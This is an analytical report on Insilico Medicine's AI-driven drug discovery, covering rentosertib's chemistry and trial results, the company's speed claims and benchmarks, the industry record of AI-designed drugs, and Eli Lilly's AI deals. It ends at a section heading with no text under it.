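The first rounds produced potent inhibitors, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved, and they blocked enzymes that the body uses to clear other drugs. Chemistry42's rules had not prevented these problems, and the team found them only through testing. The team spent the following rounds fixing them, which led to rentosertib.

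Rentosertib binds TNIK with a *K*d of 4.3 nanomolar. In a screen of 430 kinases and follow-up tests on the 42 most affected, it blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase. At higher concentrations it also blocked several other kinases that promote scarring, so it may not work through TNIK alone. In the Chemical Probes Portal's *Rentosertib*, an expert reviewer called the drug a potent TNIK inhibitor in December 2025 but noted that no published data directly showed that it engages its target. Ren and colleagues have indirect evidence that it does, because lowering the amount of TNIK in cells by another method changed gene activity in much the same way as the drug did.

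If rentosertib turns out to work mainly through kinases other than TNIK, the target PandaOmics identified, Insilico will have designed a useful molecule for a partly mistaken reason, and PandaOmics will deserve less credit for it.

The drug also reduced scarring in the lungs of mice. Two weeks of treatment shrank the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three quarters at higher doses. The effect was about as large as that of nintedanib, an approved IPF drug.

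At least nine contract laboratories in several countries contributed to the published experiments. For example, WuXi AppTec supplied the drug rentosertib, and Eurofins ran the kinase screen. Insilico chose rentosertib as a preclinical candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after identifying its target, according to *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The drug has since shown early signs of benefit in a small Phase 2 trial.

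### The speed figures and their baseline

By mid-August 2026, Insilico had produced 33 preclinical candidates with Pharma.AI, nine of them since the start of the year, according to its interim report. The report gives an average of 12 to 18 months per candidate. The obesity drug ISM0676 took 14 months, and Insilico made fewer than 200 molecules in the process. Insilico makes about 70 molecules per program on average, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*, so the number for ISM0676 may not have been low.

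All these figures come from Insilico, which also chose the baseline it compares them with. That baseline has changed. *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico gave 2.5 to "4-plus" years in July 2026, when it launched a service for testing AI models, and 4.5 years in its interim report a month later.

| Source of the baseline | Traditional time | Insilico's advantage, if it takes 15 months |
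|---|---|---|
| *AI Meets IPF*, lower end | 2.5 years | 2 times as fast |
| *AI Meets IPF*, upper end | 4 years | 3.2 times as fast |
| Interim report, August 2026 | 4.5 years | 3.6 times as fast |

Insilico did not cite a source for the 4.5 years, but the number matches a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues, who allowed one year to find hits, a year and a half to turn them into leads, and two years to refine the leads. If the number comes from that paper, the baseline describes how large drugmakers worked in the 2000s. Conventional laboratories and design software have improved since then, so a company starting today without Insilico's tools would probably take less than 4.5 years.

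The comparison also depends on when the count starts. Paul's 4.5 years begin after a target has been identified. In its interim report, Insilico counts its average from target discovery, which would make the result more impressive, but it counts ISM0676 from "project initiation". The gap between the two can be long. Insilico named ISM9528, a painkiller aimed at a new target, as a candidate in July 2026. On Insilico's August earnings call, Zhavoronkov said that a key experiment on that target had taken place almost two years earlier. The program therefore probably took at least 20 months from target discovery, so either it was slower than Insilico's average or Insilico started counting later.

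The average also leaves out programs that never produced a candidate. A company that quickly dropped its difficult programs would have a shorter average than one that persisted with them, even if both worked at the same speed. However, Insilico does not appear to save time by lowering its standards, since it usually completes 28-day animal studies before it names a candidate.

Newer software has not visibly shortened the process. Insilico Medicine had already reported an average of 12 to 18 months for its programs from 2021 to 2024. The company has produced nine candidates in less than eight months of 2026, compared with 24 in the previous five years. If each still takes about as long, the higher rate must come mainly from running more programs at once.

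### How much known targets help

Zhavoronkov told investors that six of the 33 programs are first-in-class, meaning nobody else is working on those targets for the same diseases. The other 27 are meant to be best-in-class, which usually means a better drug against a target competitors have already chosen.

Insilico spent eight months checking that the idea behind the new pain target was sound, partly by studying mice that lacked the gene. A company working on a known target can often skip most of this work because other researchers have already done it. Its chemists may also have published structures to work from and competing drugs to compare with their own. For example, Insilico tested its lipoprotein(a) pill, ISM0900, in monkeys against muvalaplin, Lilly's experimental drug of the same kind.

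A baseline of 4.5 years is probably too long for Insilico's portfolio of 27 known targets and six new ones. If, for illustration, a traditional program took 2.5 years on a known target and 4.5 years on a new one, the average for this mix would be about 2.9 years. Insilico, at 15 months, would then be 2.3 times as fast.

Insilico has a commercial reason to favor known targets. Zhavoronkov said that large drugmakers usually want a novel target only after a Phase 2 trial has shown that it works, and that until then they prefer a new molecule against a target they already trust.

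Lilly's deal fits this pattern. The GLP-1 receptor is one of the best-understood targets in medicine, and Lilly will choose the targets for the joint research. PandaOmics may therefore have contributed little to what Lilly bought. The quality of Insilico's chemistry matters much more to this deal than its ability to find targets.

### How much fast laboratories help

The length of a program is roughly the number of design rounds times the length of each round. Better designs can reduce the number of rounds, but the length of a round depends mostly on how quickly laboratories can make and test the molecules. In the DDR1 test, the first results were ready by day 35. A 72-hour computer run is less than a tenth of that, so faster computing would have saved very little time.

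At 35 days per round, the 14 months spent on ISM0676 would allow about 12 rounds. At 50 days per round, the same work would have taken almost 20 months. Real programs are less regular, because chemists can overlap rounds and animal studies take longer than tests on enzymes. Still, a company with the same software but slower laboratories could easily take several months longer.

Insilico relies heavily on outside laboratories. In the first half of 2026, it spent $24.4 million on outside contractors, about half of its research and development costs. This total includes clinical trials, and Insilico did not separately report what it paid for making and testing new molecules. Zhavoronkov told investors that AI companies without access to fast contract laboratories in China would not catch up soon. If he is right, part of Insilico's advantage comes from laboratories that other companies could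 also hire.

The small number of molecules is better evidence that the software helps than the short timelines are, because fast laboratories can shorten timelines but don't reduce the number of molecules a company needs to make. Known targets might reduce that number, since chemists can learn from earlier drugs. Researchers could isolate the software's effect by giving two teams the same target and the same contract laboratories, but giving only one team the software.

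### Competition from general AI models

In 2026 Insilico began opening its tools to general-purpose AI models. Chemistry42+, which it launched in the second quarter, uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use external software. A chemist can type a request in ordinary language into a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the model runs the necessary chemistry tools. An AI agent called PandaClaw analyzes biological data in a similar way.

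Insilico also trains other companies' models for drug discovery, in a program called Science MMAI Gym. With the American company Liquid AI, it trained a small model to plan how chemists could make a given molecule. Insilico charges for this training, so AI companies are now its customers as well as possible competitors.

Zhavoronkov told investors that general models were already taking business from AI drug discovery companies in some areas. He considered them almost as good as Insilico's tools in target discovery. In chemistry, which he divided into more than 800 tasks, he said many of the models did not "come even close". He expected Insilico to stay ahead of its rivals until at least early 2028.

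A difference between the two fields is plausible because target discovery relies heavily on scientific papers and public gene data, which general models can learn from. Chemistry depends more on measurements of individual molecules, and companies seldom publish their failures. Zhavoronkov said that a simple algorithm with three or four inputs sometimes predicts a molecule's behavior better than any complex model, because years of experiments have shown that it works.

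However, much of the support for his view comes from tests that Insilico designed. He said that general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already do better on some target discovery tasks, but not on Insilico's benchmarks, and admitted that the company was "a little biased". One of these benchmarks, TargetBench, now covers 100 diseases, up from 38, and Insilico has added commercial potential to its criteria. A model could therefore lose points for proposing a sound target with little commercial potential. Insilico also has a financial interest in the results because it sells both the tools that do well on its benchmarks and the training that would help other models improve.

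Insilico's own results give reason to doubt that its lead in chemistry will last. The Liquid AI model is tiny by current standards, with 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). After training, it planned single steps in making a molecule better than specialized software did. A 24-billion-parameter model improved on 78 drug design tasks and matched or beat several specialized models. If small models can learn this much chemistry, larger ones probably can too. Zhavoronkov said that general models could even outperform Insilico's own on some tasks, given enough effort and Insilico's help.

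Insilico's private data may not protect it much from competitors either. Ivanenkov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the company built its training data from public sources such as ChEMBL, a free database of tested molecules. One of Chemistry42's reference sets contained more than 800,000 molecules with measured activity. At 60 to 200 molecules per program, the programs behind Insilico's 33 candidates would have added only about 2,000 to 6,600, or less than 1% of that set's size. Each of these is probably more informative than a typical public record, because Insilico knows why it kept or rejected the molecule and has tested the best ones in animals. But a large drugmaker such as Lilly has decades of similar records.

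If general models caught up in chemistry, Lilly could do more of the design work itself and would have less reason to pay for future joint research. The molecules it has already licensed would hold their value better, because a competitor would still need months of laboratory work to produce its own, and patents would normally stop it from copying Insilico's. Zhavoronkov makes a similar argument for selling drugs instead of software, telling investors that AI models change every few weeks but "assets are forever".

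## What human trials of AI-designed drugs have shown

AI-designed drugs have mostly done well in Phase 1 safety trials, but there is much less evidence that they help patients. Insilico's rentosertib, the best-documented example, improved lung capacity in a group of 18 patients, but the difference from placebo could have been due to chance. Another company has had the clearest success so far, with a drug that some people would not call AI-designed.

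### Rentosertib in 71 patients

Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the lung disease that rentosertib is meant to treat, typically live two to four years after diagnosis. The two older drugs for it, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

Insilico first tested rentosertib in healthy people. Ren and colleagues reported that 78 volunteers tolerated it in a Phase 1 trial, and a second trial in China gave similar results. The first test in patients, a Phase 2a trial called GENESIS-IPF, began in June 2023 at 22 sites in China. Enrollment took nine months, and the last patient finished in August 2024. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), in Nature Medicine, presents the results.

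A computer assigned the 71 patients at random to four groups. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib for 12 weeks, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The other 17 took a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. Patients could stay on nintedanib or pirfenidone, and about half did.

The trial mainly tested safety. Of the 17 patients on placebo, 12 (71%) had at least one side effect or other medical problem, as did 72% to 83% of patients in each rentosertib group. Serious problems were uncommon. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reported that patients who stopped treatment mostly did so because of liver toxicity or diarrhea. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium among the rarer side effects.

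Nintedanib often causes diarrhea and can harm the liver, so it may have contributed to some of these cases. But many patients would take rentosertib with one of the older drugs, so a problem with the combination would still matter.

The trial also measured forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. Average FVC rose by 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

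| Group | Average change in FVC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* points out that a gain of 98.4 mL is above the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider the smallest meaningful change. However, the confidence interval extends down to 10.9 mL, so the true average gain could be too small for patients to notice.

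### How much a small, short trial can show

The fairest test of the drug is the gap between the two groups, which was 118.7 mL. The published intervals give a rough margin of error for that gap:

118.7 ± √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 118.7 ± 130 mL

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −11 mL to +249 mL. A benefit is much more likely than harm, but the result narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance. The trial also compared three doses with placebo, which made it more likely that at least one would look effective by chance.

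One patient seems to have had a large effect on the result. When Insilico first announced the findings in November 2024, it reported an average decline of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, three times the later figure. In its account of the published trial, Insilico described an extra analysis that left out two patients, one of them on placebo. Their starting values were unreliable because their FVC had changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment.

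Leaving out the placebo patient probably explains the difference between the two announcements. An average decline of 20.3 mL across 17 patients adds up to 345 mL, and a decline of 62.3 mL across 16 patients adds up to 997 mL. The excluded patient would have had to gain about 650 mL, which fits a starting reading that was far too low.

Without that patient, the gap between the groups grows to about 161 mL and the placebo results become much more consistent. A rough reconstruction puts the true difference between 65 and 255 mL, a range that excludes zero. There is a good case for leaving out an unreliable reading, but the trial was too small to be conclusive because one patient out of 71 determines whether the result is statistically significant.

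Twelve weeks is also short for this disease. In the trials that led to nintedanib's approval, patients on placebo lost a little over 200 mL of lung capacity a year, or about 50 mL in 12 weeks. Many patients' results ordinarily vary by more than that between two breathing tests. A short trial can pick up a sudden improvement, but it can't show whether it lasts or whether patients live longer.

Insilico describes the effect as dose-dependent, meaning that higher doses worked better. This is some evidence that the drug caused the improvement. However, patients taking 30 mg twice a day received the same daily total as those taking 60 mg once a day, and Insilico has promoted only the once-daily result. A single large dose produces a higher peak in the blood, which might explain any difference between the two groups, but with 18 patients in each, it could also be due to chance.

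The patients taking 60 mg also improved on average whether or not they were on one of the older drugs. But each group had only about nine people, and Insilico wrote that larger trials would have to confirm the pattern.

The Phase 2a results were good enough to justify a larger trial, which is what a Phase 2a is for. Insilico Medicine greatly overstated them in its August 2026 interim report when it called the trial "definitive clinical evidence" that its AI-driven approach works.

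### Blood proteins and biological age

Insilico also measured proteins in the patients' blood. Levels of COL1A1, which the body uses to make the collagen in scar tissue, fell in all the rentosertib groups, with the largest drop at 60 mg once a day. Patients whose COL1A1 levels fell more tended to gain more lung capacity. IL-10, a protein that reduces inflammation, rose over time at the 60 mg dose.

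These changes make a real effect on scarring more plausible, because they don't depend on how hard a patient blows during a breathing test. They are still exploratory. When researchers measure many proteins, some will correlate with lung capacity by chance. A fall in COL1A1 also does not prove that the drug works by blocking TNIK, its intended target.

A 2026 study in Nature Biotechnology examined rentosertib and biological age. Researchers estimate biological age with aging clocks, which are statistical models trained to predict a person's age from measurements such as blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA. If the predicted age falls after treatment, the patient's biology looks younger by that measure. In the doctor's newsletter *The Arising — November 10, 2026*, Griffin (2026) reported that rentosertib had changed aging clock estimates, but argued that the drug's safety and its effect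 on breathing remain the decisive tests.

IPF raises the levels of proteins linked to inflammation and scarring, and many of the same proteins rise with age. A drug that treats the disease could therefore lower a patient's age as measured by an aging clock without slowing aging anywhere else in the body. The evidence is also somewhat circular. Insilico used aging research to choose TNIK and says the gene is a strong predictor of age in several clocks, so a drug that blocks TNIK might be expected to shift them. Nobody has shown that lowering a clock's reading makes people live longer.

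Insilico Medicine (2026) wrote in its announcement of the Phase 3 trial that its laboratory work on aging cells did not establish rentosertib as an anti-aging therapy.

### Straight to Phase 3 in China

A company would normally follow a trial like GENESIS-IPF with a Phase 2b, which tests a few doses in a larger group for longer. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip that step in China. China's drug regulator had granted rentosertib breakthrough therapy designation in May 2025, which gives a company closer contact with the regulator and can speed up review.

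Insilico announced the start of the Phase 3 trial on July 7, 2026. On September 9, it announced that it had dosed the first patient (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

The trial, GENESIS-IPF-3, should enroll 320 patients, who will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. If Insilico divides them equally, each group will have 160 patients, compared with 17 or 18 in the earlier trial. The margin of error for the comparison would then fall from about 130 mL to about 43 mL if patients' results vary as much as they did before, but they will probably vary more over a year.

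A margin of that size should be just enough to detect a useful drug. Nerandomilast, which the FDA approved for IPF in October 2025, reduced the loss of lung capacity over a year by about 69 mL compared with placebo. Its maker, Boehringer Ingelheim, enrolled 1,177 patients in three groups to show this. Insilico's trial could miss the effect by chance if rentosertib works about as well as nerandomilast, but should show it clearly if the drug really restores around 100 mL.

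Skipping Phase 2b saves Insilico perhaps two years, but the choice of once-daily dosing rests on very few patients. The Belgian company Galapagos took a similar risk with an earlier IPF drug, ziritaxestat. It tested the drug in 23 patients for 12 weeks, and lung capacity held up better in those on the drug than in those on placebo. Galapagos then went straight to two Phase 3 trials with about 1,300 patients, but stopped both in 2021 because the drug's benefits did not justify its risks.

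Positive results in a longer Phase 2 trial don't guarantee success in Phase 3 either. FibroGen's pamrevlumab slowed the disease in a 48-week Phase 2 trial with 103 patients but then failed in Phase 3.

Insilico's management expects results in 2029. An earlier press report implied late 2027 at the soonest, which is no longer realistic. The first patient won't finish 52 weeks of treatment until about September 2027, so every other patient would have had to start at almost the same time for results to be ready that year.

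Even reporting results in 2029 would require faster enrollment than in GENESIS-IPF, which enrolled about eight patients a month. At that rate, enrolling 320 patients would take 40 months and delay the results until 2031. To report in 2029, Insilico needs to enroll at least 12 patients a month. That seems achievable with more hospitals, especially since the trial's leaders include Nanshan Zhong, one of China's best-known lung specialists.

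### The stalled American program

Insilico had also planned a combined Phase 2b and Phase 3 trial in the United States, but it disclosed in its interim report that it had made its US IND application for the rentosertib pill inactive, citing "changes in our R&D strategies". A company can't give a drug to new trial patients under an inactive application, but it can ask the FDA to reactivate the application. Inactive status differs from a clinical hold, in which the FDA stops a trial, usually over safety.

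A smaller American trial could still provide a check on the Chinese results. Insilico designed it much like GENESIS-IPF, with 12 weeks of treatment and a planned enrollment of 60 adults. It began in February 2024 and was still enrolling in mid-2025. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT05975983*, a page for tracking whether companies report trials on time, lists a completion date of February 28, 2026 and a legal deadline for results one year later.

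Insilico argues that its results should apply elsewhere because its Chinese patients resembled a large British group of IPF patients. The American data would test that directly. They would also add to the evidence on liver problems, which matters more than another small and uncertain estimate of the benefit.

### Insilico's other drugs in human trials

On its August earnings call, Insilico Medicine counted one drug in Phase 3, one in Phase 2 and eight Phase 1 trials under way. Partners run some of these. The main programs are:

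| Drug | Disease | Stage | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | IPF | Phase 3 | First patient dosed, September 2026 |
| Garutadustat | Ulcerative colitis | Phase 2a | First patient dosed, December 2025 |
| ISM6331 | Mesothelioma and other solid tumors | Phase 1 | FDA Fast Track status, July 2026 |
| ISM3412 | Cancers that lack the MTAP gene | Phase 1 | First patient dosed, 2025 |
| ISM9682 (Stemline) | Tumors with unstable chromosomes | Phase 1 | First patient dosed, early 2026 |
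| ISM4808 (TaiGen) | Anemia in chronic kidney disease | Phase 1 | First volunteer dosed, March 2026 |
| ISM8969 (Hygtia) | Parkinson's disease and inflammation | Phase 1 | First volunteer dosed, June 2026 |

The remaining Phase 1 drugs appear to be cancer treatments that Insilico licensed to Exelixis and Stemline or is developing with Fosun. China's regulator also cleared an inhaled form of rentosertib for human trials in April 2026. Insilico hopes inhalation will get more of the drug into the lungs and less into the rest of the body, which might reduce side effects such as diarrhea.

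Garutadustat is the next drug likely to show whether it helps patients. It blocks enzymes called PHD1 and PHD2, which normally break down a protein that helps protect the lining of the gut. Insilico designed it to stay mostly in the gut, because blocking these enzymes elsewhere can raise the production of red blood cells. (ISM4808 blocks enzymes of the same family to do exactly that in people with anemia.)

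Healthy volunteers in Australia and China tolerated garutadustat well, with no serious side effects. Small trials give noisy results. In the single-dose part of the Australian trial, for example, seven of the 14 volunteers on placebo reported a medical problem, compared with five of the 38 on the drug.

The current trial will enroll about 80 people with ulcerative colitis, according to FLCube's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in Phase IIa Study of AI‑Designed ISM5411*. Safety is again the main measure. The investigators will also record how many patients go into remission and check the gut lining for healing, so the trial could give an early sign of benefit.

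ISM6331 blocks the TEAD proteins, which switch on genes that some tumors need to grow. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often depends on them. The drug has the FDA's Fast Track status for patients whose disease has progressed after immunotherapy and chemotherapy. The status gives Insilico more frequent meetings with the agency and possibly a quicker review, but it does not mean the FDA has judged that the drug works.

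In the first results, three patients took the starting dose of 15 mg without severe side effects. One patient's cancer remained stable, and the other two patients' cancers got worse. Such results are normal at a starting dose. Insilico planned to raise the dose in steps to 170 mg, so these results are almost no help in judging whether the drug can shrink tumors.

Insilico has not reported an outright clinical failure, but most drugs fail because they show no benefit in Phase 2, and most of these trials are too early to show that. At the usual failure rate, several of these drugs will fail.

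### The record across the industry

The most widely cited count comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) by Jayatunga and colleagues, who followed drugs from AI-focused companies to the end of 2023. The comparison below uses the BIO success rates for 2011 to 2020.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Plausible range | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
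| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68% to 97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% | 29% |

The plausible range is a 95% confidence interval. In Phase 1, even the bottom of the range is well above the industry average, so the result is unlikely to be luck. In Phase 2, the range is so wide that AI could have halved the usual success rate or doubled it.

The Phase 1 advantage may have causes other than better molecules. The count includes older compounds for which AI only suggested a new use, and some of those had already passed safety tests. The industry average also includes drugs that large companies dropped for business reasons, whereas a young company with only two or three drugs has strong reasons to keep developing them. Some of the advantage is probably real, because software can screen out molecules that dissolve poorly or interfere with other drugs, but the real advantage is likely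 smaller than the gap between 88% and 52%.

The individual cases are more informative than the averages, partly because AI did very different jobs in them.

| Drug | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, later Takeda) | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Succeeded in Phase 3 for psoriasis, 2025 |
| Baricitinib (Lilly) | Matched an existing arthritis drug to COVID-19 | FDA approval for COVID-19, 2022 |
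| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Matched an existing compound to an inherited disease that causes bowel polyps | Positive early results, 2025 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Matched an existing compound to a disease of the brain's blood vessels | Dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Helped choose a target and design a molecule for eczema | Failed in Phase 2a, 2023 |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Helped design a molecule for obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase 1, 2022 |

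Recursion's drug REC-994 is a reason for caution about the rentosertib results. In a trial of 62 patients, brain scans after a year suggested that the highest dose was shrinking abnormal blood vessels, which Recursion presented as encouraging. When the company followed the patients for longer, the trend disappeared, and it ended the program.

BEN-2293 failed for a more common reason, as the ointment was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo did. The software had helped make a usable drug, but blocking the chosen targets did not treat the disease, and a better molecule aimed at the same targets could not fix that.

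### What counts as AI-designed

pharmaphorum described zasocitinib as AI-designed when it reported Takeda's Phase 3 success. The software company Schrödinger helped Nimbus design it, mainly with simulations that use the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule binds. Machine learning helped the chemists search through more molecules, but no generative model invented the drug. The target, an immune protein called TYK2, was already familiar, and Bristol-Myers Squibb had a drug against it on the market by 2022.

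Insilico uses a narrower definition, calling GENESIS-IPF-3 the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. The claim is defensible only because of the word "generative", since zasocitinib had entered Phase 3 years earlier. By a much looser definition, the first approval came in 2022, for Lilly's baricitinib. Lilly had long sold the drug for arthritis when BenevolentAI used its software to identify it as a possible COVID-19 treatment.

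The dispute over what counts as an AI drug affects success rates as well as publicity. A company can count an old compound with a new use when it wants a longer list of AI drugs, and exclude the compound if it fails. Even the narrowest definition is debatable, since chemists also shape every molecule. Critics of DSP-1181, which Exscientia promoted as the first AI-designed drug in human trials, pointed out that it resembled haloperidol, an antipsychotic from the 1950s.

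The software contributed different things to different drugs, so it is more useful to consider each drug's results separately. A success for rentosertib would be evidence that AI can find a new target, since nobody had tried to treat IPF by blocking TNIK. Zasocitinib is evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a target that others have already proved.

### What the record implies for Lilly's drugs

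Zasocitinib is the closer precedent for what Lilly bought. Lilly's pill probably targets the GLP-1 receptor. Millions of patients have benefited from drugs that activate this receptor, so a well-made molecule should have better odds in Phase 2 than the average drug. The main risks are liver damage, nausea and a half-life too short for weekly dosing.

These are mostly problems of chemistry, and AI-designed drugs have their best record in Phase 1, which is mildly encouraging for Lilly. But Phase 1 trials are short and small, and Pfizer found the liver problems with its GLP-1 pills only after testing them in more people. Liver toxicity was also one of the main reasons patients stopped taking rentosertib. This shows that Insilico's software can't reliably design drugs that avoid such problems, though it isn't evidence against the GLP-1 pill, because the two drugs are unrelated.

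The industry's record can also be turned into a rough estimate of success. With the older industry rates, a preclinical candidate has about a 5% chance of approval. Replacing only the Phase 1 rate with the 88% from Jayatunga and colleagues raises this to 9%. Using their 40% for Phase 2 as well raises it to 13%:

0.69 × 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.13

The first number is the chance of reaching human trials, and the last two are the usual success rates for Phase 3 and approval. The 9% is easier to defend because the Phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs.

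Even under the more generous estimate, the deal would be worth less than a tenth of its headline value. The worked example assumed a 7% chance of approval, which made the milestone payments worth about $91 million today. Raising that chance to 13%, and the odds of the earlier payments to match, makes them worth about $146 million. The upfront payment would bring Insilico's total to about $261 million.

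Rentosertib's Phase 3 results will probably change this estimate less than they change Insilico's share price. If the drug fails because blocking TNIK doesn't help patients, that would be weak evidence about a GLP-1 pill. A failure caused by liver damage would be more worrying for Lilly, because it would raise doubts about how well Insilico's chemistry and animal tests predict safety in people. Lilly should have its own evidence by 2029, since a Phase 1 trial that began in 2027 would be over by then.

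## Lilly's other AI deals and those of its rivals

Lilly made about a dozen AI agreements between 2024 and the end of 2026, and the $115 million for Insilico is the largest known upfront payment among them. Both that payment and the deal's headline value are a little over twice the industry median for similar deals. But Lilly agreed to pay nearly as much to a Chinese company that doesn't specialize in AI, so the size of the payment is weak evidence that Lilly has special confidence in AI-designed drugs.

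### Five ways to obtain AI-designed drugs

| Route | Typical cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Build its own tools | Hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | The tools become outdated or don't lead to better drugs |
| Rent software | Tens of thousands to tens of millions of dollars | Rivals can rent the same software |
| Commission research | Tens of millions upfront, plus milestones | The partner never produces a usable molecule |
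| License finished candidates | Tens of millions to over $100 million upfront, plus milestones and the cost of trials | The drug fails in people, or the seller kept its best ones |
| Buy a company | Often $1 billion or more | The main drug fails, or the scientists leave |

A drugmaker that builds or rents AI tools pays for all its failed programs. If it buys a finished candidate instead, the seller has already paid for the failures up to that point. Lilly's agreement with Insilico combines a license with commissioned research.

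Prices rise steeply once a drug has worked in patients. Takeda paid $4 billion upfront for the Nimbus subsidiary that owned zasocitinib, the psoriasis drug, after a successful Phase 2b trial. That is about 35 times what Lilly paid Insilico.

Software prices vary even more. In January 2026, GSK agreed to pay the American company Noetik $50 million upfront, plus milestone payments, in a deal for its AI models of cancer. An average subscription to Insilico's software costs about $27,000 a year.

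### What Lilly is building

Lilly announced in October 2025 that it would build a supercomputer with 1,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Buntz, 2026, *Lilly and NVIDIA unveil $1B co-innovation lab in South San Francisco*). It has since installed them, according to AI Directory, a website that summarized a *Financial Times* report on Lilly's AI spending.

In January, NVIDIA (2026) called Lilly's machine the most powerful in the drug industry. Two months later Roche added 2,176 Blackwell chips, bringing its total to more than 3,500, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drugmakers. Lilly's machine no longer gives it an obvious advantage over its largest rivals, though the number of chips a company has is a poor guide to the quality of its drugs.

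Nvidia and Lilly are also setting up a joint laboratory near San Francisco. Robots will run experiments around the clock, AI models will learn from the results, and scientists will use the models to plan further experiments. The two companies will invest up to $1 billion over five years. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Nvidia, but the article reports that Nvidia described a joint investment without explaining the financial terms. If Lilly pays half, its share is up to $100 million a year, which is slightly less than the upfront payment to Insilico and less than 1% of Lilly's annual research spending.

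Competitors may find Lilly's data harder to match than its computers. In September 2025, Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets smaller biotechnology companies use AI models that Lilly trained on its own experiments. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025), the data cost more than $1 billion to obtain and cover hundreds of thousands of molecules. They include measurements of how the body handles each drug and whether it is safe. Lilly's collection is probably at least 30 times as large as the one Insilico has built from its own programs.

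Biotechnology companies get access to TuneLab in exchange for helping to train its models on their own data. *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs* (Buntz, 2025) describes the method, called federated learning. A company runs Lilly's model on its own computers and adjusts it using its own test results. It then sends back only the changes to the model, which improve the shared version. Neither Lilly nor the company receives the other's raw data.

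About 100 companies were working with Lilly in this way by mid-2026. Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, compared the arrangement to Apple's App Store. Lilly gets better models without paying for the extra experiments. It also gets to know companies whose drugs it might later want to license.

### Lilly's outside partners

Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has designed small molecules for Lilly since January 2024. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, and the total could reach about $1.75 billion. Isomorphic had hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the goal to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). This suggests that Lilly still had no drug from the agreement in human trials nearly three years after it began, a normal wait for commissioned research.

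Lilly has commissioned other research closer to its main business. Superluminal Medicines uses AI to look for drugs that target G protein-coupled receptors, according to Close Concerns' *Lilly partners with AI platform Chai Discovery to accelerate biologics discovery*. The GLP-1 receptor belongs to this family, so Lilly had Superluminal working on similar chemistry about seven months before it signed the Insilico license.

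Lilly's January 2026 agreement with Chai Discovery falls between renting AI software and building it. Chai sells AI software for designing antibodies. Competitors can usually get the same rented software, but Chai is using Lilly's data to train a custom version that only Lilly can use, according to LQ Ventures' *Lucid Diligence Brief*. The companies did not disclose the price.

Two later agreements cover larger molecules. In April, Lilly hired Profluent to design enzymes that make large changes to DNA. Lilly will have exclusive rights to the resulting medicines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026). *Eli Lilly Inks $2.25B AI Genetics Research Pact With Profluent* (Barbarino, 2026) reports that the $2.25 billion consists of milestone payments and excludes an upfront payment. On December 1, Lilly expanded its work with Biolojic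 Design, an Israeli company that designs antibodies by computer. *Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact* (Taylor, 2026) put the conditional payments at more than $1 billion.

Lilly has been the supplier in its dealings with the American company Insitro. It let Insitro use some of its intellectual property, according to BioPharma Dive, and Insitro was one of the first companies to join TuneLab. Sharing technology this way carries a risk, because the recipient may also work with Lilly's competitors. In October 2026, pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) reported a $1.5 billion partnership between Insitro and one such competitor, AstraZeneca.

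In June 2026 Lilly also bought a small stake in Absci, an AI company, investing $40 million to lead a $100 million share sale. Absci used AI to design ABS-201, an injected antibody for hair loss and endometriosis, and released positive Phase 1 safety data on the day the investment closed. *Eli Lilly just placed a $40 million bet* (Lazarus, 2026) quotes Absci's chief executive, Sean McClain, as saying that the money buys Lilly "tickets to the game". In other words, Lilly can follow the drug more closely and will gain if Absci's value rises, for about a third of the price of the Insilico license.

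Lilly has spent far more buying whole companies, but mainly for their treatments. Its purchases in spring 2026 included CrossBridge Bio, Kelonia Therapeutics and a third cancer company for up to $2.3 billion, according to a BioSpace article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026).

### Why Lilly buys from a company it may be ahead of

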